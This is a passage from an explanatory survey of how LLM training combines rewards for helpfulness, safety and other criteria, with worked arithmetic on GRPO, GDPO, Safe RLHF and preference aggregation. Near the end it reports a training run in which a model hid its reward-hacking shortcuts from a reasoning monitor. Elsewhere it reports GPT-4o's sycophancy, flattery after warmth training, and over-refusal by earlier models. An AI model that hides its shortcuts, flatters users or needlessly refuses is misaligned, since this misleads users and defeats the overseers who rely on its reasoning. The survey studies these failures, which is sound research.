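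Their other two models make this conclusion less certain. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 49.5% to 41.4% and raised its rate of harmful answers from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since both criteria got worse, this is failed training rather than a trade-off. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA with SafeChain, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The SafeChain examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, so they probably resembled what this model already wrote. Huang and colleagues suggest that such familiar examples do less damage.

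The severe loss from short refusals could have a similar cause. All those examples contain the same brief reasoning, and a model may learn to think briefly about everything. Length alone is unlikely to explain the loss, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites another study in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, not assuming that a loss is inevitable. Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning throughout, so their results don't show how large the loss would have been with training against a reward.

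In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on preference pairs of responses about company filings, using a form of DPO with an added term that kept the preferred responses likely. Most pairs favoured long analytical answers over shortened ones with the figures removed. The rest favoured commands that named the right software tool. Yuan then tested three skills with eight random seeds. Only one of the skills, writing such commands, had appeared in the training pairs.

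Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting three facts from a passage, by 3.52 points at writing a structured command for a software tool, and by 30 points at sorting requests into five categories. The average loss, 11.4 points, is not close to any of the three. The sorting task required a label of a few tokens, the output least like the long answers that training favoured. This is consistent with the idea that a preference for one format damages performance in others, but three tasks and one small model are too little evidence to establish it.

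Careless scoring can also make a trade-off appear where none exists. Partway through training, Yuan's models began to write "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the reverse. Their extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching, but 98.8% when both forms counted as correct.

Changing a model's tone can also make other behavior worse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models became less reliable and more inclined to flatter users after training on responses rewritten to sound caring. The rewriting instructions were to preserve every factual detail. If the rewriting followed them, errors in the examples can't explain this result. Reassuring people and agreeing with them may rely on the same features of the network, so that training one also strengthens the other.

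### From refusals to safe completions

Some conflicts between helpfulness and safety depend on how developers define the criteria. If safety means refusing every suspicious request, a cautious but useful answer to such a request counts as unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced this definition when it trained GPT-5. Under the new definition, safety depends mainly on the content of the response, although the model should still refuse a user who clearly states an intent to cause harm.

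One example is a pair of requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to refuse requests that seemed to have harmful intent, answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the more suspicious one. This training made the model unsafe or unhelpful depending on the wording.

In the new method, one reward model scores safety s from 0 to 1 and another scores helpfulness h from 0 to 1. The reward is

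h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. Suppose the reward is the product of helpfulness (h) and safety (s). A full answer to a risky request might have h = 0.9 and s = 0.1, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer without the dangerous details might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. A rule that rewards only refusals on such a request would give the general answer no reward.

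OpenAI compared the two approaches in a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. People judged the responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activities, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

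The first two columns are the better comparison because o3 and GPT-5 differ in much more than safety training. Helpfulness rose without any loss of safety, so the model trained to refuse had been below the Pareto front. People also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's responses clearly unsafe.

Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. Safety improved on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, declined slightly on openly malicious requests about illegal activities, and stayed about the same elsewhere. On malicious requests overall, the helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and concrete safe alternatives score 3. The human comparisons are stronger evidence because the judges decided for themselves what was helpful.

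On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models in the controlled pair were equally safe, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Of GPT-5's unsafe responses to these prompts, 14.7% could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Safe completions remove only part of the conflict between helpfulness and safety. GPT-5 gives less detail than o3 to a professional who needs exact figures for a licensed fireworks display, because the same figures could help someone cause harm. A general answer to such a request is on the Pareto front only if the model can't establish who is asking.

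Later work has kept moving away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on safe responses with explanations and alternatives, and proposes a method that adds these without changing the decision to refuse.

The choice of definition also affects comparisons between models. Reflection's test counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even if the response stays general and leaves out the dangerous details. OpenAI's reward could give the same response a high score. A model trained for safe completions may therefore look less safe on Reflection's test than one that refuses.

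## What happens when several criteria are combined in one reward

OpenAI multiplied its helpfulness and safety scores to train GPT-5. Most developers add their scores instead. With weights of w and 1 − w, a response that scores r₁ on one criterion and r₂ on the other earns

w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₂

Training uses only this total, so it can't distinguish between responses that reach the same total in different ways.

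### How opposed criteria cancel

Suppose one response scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. With equal weights, both earn a reward of 0.5. If the policy produces only these two responses, every group is tied, so all advantages are zero and the policy stagnates, even though the two responses differ as much as possible on each criterion.

A small change in the weights breaks the tie. At w = 0.51, the helpful response earns 0.51 and the safe one 0.49. The plain policy gradient moves towards the helpful response 50 times more slowly than if helpfulness were the only criterion. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also 50 times smaller, so its advantages are the same as if safety had no weight. At w = 0.49, its advantages favour the safe response just as strongly. Without a KL penalty, a change of 0.02 in the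 weight can therefore determine which extreme the policy ends up at.

Criteria can also cancel each other out when their gradients point in opposite directions. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that a policy can get stuck at a poor compromise because leaving it would temporarily worsen one criterion. Their method, PLC, shrinks a criterion's negative advantage when the other criteria gain. If a response has an advantage of 1 on one criterion and −1 on another, the equally weighted average is normally 0. With its temperature set to 1, PLC multiplies the −1 by 0.54, which raises the average to 0.23.

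By the same arithmetic, the safe response also gets 0.23. In this example, PLC therefore restarts training by reinforcing both extremes at the expense of all other responses. In practice, PLC did better than this example suggests. A judge model gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness after PLC, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 after GAPO, the gradient-balancing method from the previous section.

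### A compromise that no weighting selects

A third response that scores (0.4, 0.4) has a weighted sum of 0.4 whatever the weights are. The two extremes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), earn w and 1 − w, and at least one of these is always 0.5 or more. So no weighting makes the compromise the best response, even though neither extreme beats it on both criteria. If the compromise scored (0.6, 0.6), it would have the highest sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

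The compromise can be worth selecting even though a policy that gives each extreme half the time beats it on both criteria, with an average of 0.5 on each. Under that policy, half the users get a detailed but unsafe answer, and the rest get a safe answer that is useless.

Rules that don't add the scores can prefer the compromise:

| Rule | Reward of (1, 0) | Reward of (0, 1) | Reward of (0.4, 0.4) |
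|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The drawback of a product is that if all the responses in a group have a safety score of zero, they all get a reward of zero, and the policy learns nothing from their differences in helpfulness. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, compared sums and products on small models. The two rules gave almost identical results for helpfulness and safety. On science questions with a required answer format, the product scored 9 points lower than the sum with one model and 3 points higher with another. The product's advantage in the table depends on there being a compromise that a sum would miss, and many tasks may not have one.

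### Normalising each criterion separately

GRPO loses further information because it adds the rewards before normalising them, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows. For example, a group might have two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two criteria. If one response meets neither criterion and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and 1. If the other response meets both criteria, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and 1, so the update is no stronger than when it meets only one. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 0.71 in place of 1.)

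GDPO, a method from January 2026, normalises each criterion within the group before adding the results. The response that meets one criterion still gets an advantage of 1, but the response that meets both now gets 2. GDPO then divides all advantages by their standard deviation across the batch, so that adding criteria doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO does not fix the cancellation described above. For two responses that score (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first criterion gives advantages of 1 and −1, the second gives −1 and 1, and the sums are zero. The advantages also cancel for three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one criterion and 0, 0, 1 on the other, because the two criteria give exactly opposite advantages. Liu and colleagues suggest, however, that GDPO would keep a signal in this case.

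GDPO can separate equal totals when the group contains other responses too. Suppose four responses score (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). GRPO treats the first three alike. GDPO gives the first an advantage of 0.73 and the next two 0.42 each, because only one response met the first criterion. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, a response's advantage under GRPO depends only on its total if the rest of the group stays the same. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. A developer who values both criteria equally might want equal totals to count equally, but GDPO gives more weight to whichever criterion varies less within the group.

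### What GDPO improved

Liu and colleagues trained three models on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. With the smallest model, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped at first, then recovered. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to decline again and its longest responses became much longer, while GDPO kept improving on both rewards. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets.

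| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

All the trained models were less accurate on this test than before training, but GDPO shortened the answers with a smaller loss of accuracy. On easier tests it often raised accuracy as well. Liu and colleagues attribute GRPO's late decline to inaccurate advantages, but the runs don't isolate that cause.

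They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which would distinguish meeting one criterion from meeting two. On a tool-use task, the resulting policy chose tools almost as well as one trained with ordinary GRPO, but none of its outputs had the required format, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO and 81% for GDPO.

Changing the weights had little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by about a percentage point or less. GRPO's normalisation partly explains this. On a problem that every response gets wrong, only the length reward varies within the group, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight.

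Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better than a plain sum. Under a plain sum, a short wrong answer and a long right one both score 1, the same tie as between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under the conditional rule, the wrong answer scores 0, the long right answer 1 and a short right answer 2. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

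Later comparisons make GDPO's benefits look less general. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies noise. In one of their examples, the policy has almost mastered one criterion, and its scores on that criterion differ only by random fluctuations of 0.05. GDPO turns these into advantages of 1.41, nearly as large as the 1.73 that a real success receives on the other criterion, and the wrong response ranks highest. On tool-use tasks, GDPO beat GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.8% to 32.6%) but trailed it with a 3-billion-parameter one (35.6% to 36.3%).

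SAW weights each criterion in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a criterion counts for less once its scores stop varying. Adding it to GDPO raised the larger model's accuracy to 36.6%. The methods differ by about one point, so none of these rankings is secure.

On helpfulness and safety, the criteria most relevant to RLHF, Liang and colleagues found that GDPO performed about as well as a plain sum of the rewards. It scored slightly lower on one of three test sets and practically the same on the other two. Learned rewards rarely tie exactly, so summing them may lose less information for GDPO to recover.

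Ye and colleagues did find that it beat GRPO with continuous scores when they trained models to caption images. They also report that an earlier system with a narrow reward raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score for useful detail from 70.0 to 82.6, but tripled the length of its captions and lowered its score in head-to-head comparisons from −34.0 to −50.6. Rewarding correctness, coverage and fluency together improved both scores over the starting model's, to 75.0 and −3.8.

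### Constraints in place of weights

Choosing weights is hard because they have no natural unit. A developer may find it easier to state a minimum, such as an average safety score of 0.4, and ask for as much helpfulness as that allows. This is the idea behind Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023. In the general form given by Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, the policy trains on

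helpfulness + λ × (safety − minimum)

along with the usual KL penalty. The multiplier λ rises while average safety is below the minimum and falls while it is above, but never goes below zero. At any moment the policy is still training on a weighted sum. The difference is that the weight adjusts itself until the policy meets the target.

The minimum applies to the average safety score. If it is set at 0.4, the best policy for the three responses above gives the unsafe helpful response 60% of the time and the safe useless one 40% of the time. Its average helpfulness is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for always giving the compromise. This policy meets the minimum exactly, although most of its responses have a safety score of zero. A developer who wants every response to be reasonably safe has to write that into the safety score, for example by giving a very low score to anything dangerous.

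Reaching that 60–40 split is also difficult. The helpful response gets a higher reward when λ is below 1, and the safe one does when λ is above 1. If λ is slightly below 1, the policy shifts towards the helpful response, average safety drops, λ rises above 1, and the policy shifts back towards the safe response.

Li and colleagues give a simple case in which such swings grow. Each update moves the policy by a tenth of the multiplier's distance from the solution, and the multiplier by a tenth of the policy's distance. Their combined distance from the solution then grows by 0.5% per step and is about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps. The average policy over all steps can still be close to the solution, but developers release the last one. This case leaves out the KL penalty, which steadies the policy, so it shows only that the basic method isn't guaranteed to converge.

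Their remedy computes each update from a prediction of the next policy and λ. They prove that the last policy then converges to the solution if training can set every response's probability freely. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy ends up in a neighbourhood of the solution.

### Averaging policies

Another approach is to train a separate policy for each criterion and combine the policies afterwards. Ramé and colleagues proposed the best-known version, rewarded soups, in 2023. All the policies start from the same model, and the developer averages their parameters. The developer can then change the balance between criteria by averaging again with different weights, without further training.

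In an idealised softmax policy with one parameter per response, this gives nothing that a weighted sum couldn't. Averaging the parameters of two optimal policies multiplies their exponential factors:

exp(r₁/β)^w × exp(r₂/β)^(1−w) = exp( (w r₁ + (1 − w) r₂) / β )

The right-hand side is the factor for the weighted sum, so the soup is the same policy that training on the sum would produce, and it misses the (0.4, 0.4) compromise for the same reason. The parameters of a real network don't map so simply onto log-probabilities, and the average can be worse than this formula suggests. In a single comparison, Tan and colleagues, who developed a competing method, averaged policies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The soup's mean score on the two criteria was 6.18, while the two specialists scored 6.13 and 7.13, and PLC scored 7.49.

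Liang and colleagues make the broadest case against combining rewards. They argue that reward weights control the balance unreliably because reward scales differ, and that conflicting rewards interfere within each update. They propose combining policies instead. Their method, PRISM, uses one set of network weights with a different learned prefix for each criterion, so the model can act as several policies. Another prefix is trained to produce responses that fail on any criterion. To generate text, PRISM adds the token scores from the criteria's policies and subtracts those from the failure policy. Each policy needs its own pass through the network, so computation grows with the number of criteria.

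PRISM's largest gain was on science questions, where it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's overall score to 62.7, compared with 45.0 for the best alternative. Most of that gain came from formatting. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with at most 28% for the other methods. Its accuracy was 33.0%, compared with at most 30.8% for the others. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRISM's overall lead was 0.6 points. On helpfulness and safety, it scored 0.04 to 0.15 points higher than the alternatives on all three test sets, where average scores were between 3 and 6.

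The slogan overstates how different the method is. According to the paper's derivation, the combined policy is optimal for a weighted sum of the rewards minus γ times a penalty for failing on any one criterion, so only the penalty distinguishes it from an ordinary weighted sum. If the penalty is 1 minus the lower of the two scores, and the two reward weights are equal and add up to 1 + γ, as PRISM requires, the (0.4, 0.4) compromise becomes the best response once γ exceeds one third. But γ was 0.05 in the tests that varied the balance between criteria.

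Reflection avoided some of these choices by using different criteria for different tasks. It trained one expert model for coding and other agent work and another for conversation and safety. The final Beam model generated its own responses and learned to match an expert's token probabilities on them. Reflection used only the agent expert for maths and code, only the conversation expert for safety and chat, and each expert for half of the instruction-following responses.

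This doesn't show how the model handles a prompt that belongs to both kinds of task. When Reflection put hard reasoning problems into ordinary conversations, reasoning didn't get noticeably worse, but models sometimes ignored small changes in the prompt, such as a request for a different output format.

### When an added reward changes something else

A developer usually adds a criterion to improve one behaviour, but the total reward applies to every behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding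 sycophancy in check".

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward deducts 0.3 for flattery and the new signal adds 0.5. If the primary reward has 60% of the total weight and the new signal has 40%, flattery gains 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02. By the growth equation, flattery now spreads, even though the primary reward still deducts 0.3 for it.

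OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its offline tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small share of users also looked good. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings among other signals, so this one partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to get. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

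Beam's needless questions in ordinary chat, described earlier, came from rewards on tool tasks. No reward favoured them in chat, but the same weights produce responses to both kinds of task, so the habit spread. Mixing tasks can therefore combine criteria even when no formula adds them up. Reflection gives no figures for how much its penalties in the chat reward reduced the questions.

In the third case, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this case, which occurred in a small training run unconnected to any released model. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, shortcut-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became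 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The growth equation predicts the direction of this change. A shortcut earns the task reward whether or not the reasoning mentions it, but only a mentioned shortcut risks the penalty, so selection favours the unmentioned ones. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the penalised run. The quoted passage doesn't report whether shortcuts also became more common in the comparable run, so the 26% increase may have had another cause. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why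 Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### One reward model for people who disagree

Criteria can also conflict because raters have different preferences. Suppose 60% of raters are beginners, who prefer a detailed explanation to a brief one 90% of the time, and 40% are experts, who prefer the brief one 90% of the time. The detailed explanation then wins 58% of the pooled comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it 0.32 points higher than the brief one. The true gap is 2.2 points in favour of the detailed explanation for beginners and 2.2 points in favour of the brief one for experts. If the reference model gives both explanations equally often and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the detailed one 96% of the time, including to experts.

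*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is or which criterion they applied. If some raters judge helpfulness and others judge harmlessness, a reward model trained on their pooled choices combines the two criteria with weights that nobody chose.

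When every pair of responses is equally common in the pooled data, the Bradley–Terry fit makes each response's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. The reward model therefore ranks responses by total wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A's win rates against the other two add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's to 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 and C's to 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of raters prefer A.

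B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last, but its lead depends on C. If the dataset contained no comparisons with C, the reward model would put A first. The response the policy learns to give can therefore depend on which other responses the developer happened to collect.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range is a sign that people may disagree about the response, and a cautious developer can avoid such responses. The range doesn't show who disagrees or why.

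Labelling procedures can hide disagreement between raters before any reward model is trained on the data. Five people judged each pair of responses for Beam, and Reflection used the mean of the three ratings that agreed most. If the ratings were 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1, the recorded label would be 4.7, while the mean of all five is 3.2. This procedure removes careless ratings, but also those of a minority with a consistent view. Reflection found that a single quality factor had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference across its nine criteria, as expected if a single scale were enough. That result concerns conflict between criteria, so a minority of raters could still want something different.

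### Max-min rewards and preference games

A developer who can identify the groups can train a reward model for each and maximise the worst-off group's average reward. Chakraborty and colleagues applied this max-min rule to RLHF in 2024. It prevents a majority from deciding everything, but it ignores how many people each group contains. Suppose one response gives 99% of users a reward of 0.9 and the other 1% a reward of 0.3, while another gives everyone 0.4. Max-min picks the second response, even though this lowers the large group's reward by 0.5 and raises the small group's by only 0.1.

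The rule also compares rewards that have no common scale. Adding a constant to every score from one group's reward model can change which group counts as worst off. Measuring each group's gain over the reference model removes the arbitrary constant, but a point may still not mean the same to both groups.

Because the max-min rule uses average scores, it can still favour mixing extremes. If two groups score three responses (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the max-min policy gives each extreme half the time, since each group then averages 0.5. When the model can identify a user's group, it can do better than any single policy by giving each user the response their group prefers. Tailoring responses this way seems harmless for beginners and experts, but it would be a poor way to settle a disagreement about facts or safety.

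Game-theoretic methods do not assume that each response has a score. Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. This handles majority cycles, which no set of scores can represent. For example, suppose ten people rank three responses. Three people rank them 1, 2, 3; three rank them 2, 3, 1; three rank them 3, 1, 2; and one ranks them 3, 2, 1. A majority then prefers response 1 to 2 (six votes to four), 2 to 3 (six to four), and 3 to 1 (seven to three).

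Response 3 has the most wins, 11 compared with 10 and 9, so a Bradley–Terry reward model puts it first. With a small enough β, the policy gives it to everyone, though six of the ten people would rather have response 2. The Nash policy gives the three responses 25%, 50% and 25% of the time. Against this mixture, each response wins half the time. Response 1, for example, wins 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.5.

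The drawback is that the answer a user gets depends on chance. Training also needs a model that compares pairs, and a policy trained against itself can circle around the solution, as the multiplier in Safe RLHF can. Tan and colleagues object that methods that treat each criterion as a separate player can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them, because no player makes concessions.

Nash learning doesn't protect minority preferences either. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the Nash policy without a KL penalty gives that response every time.
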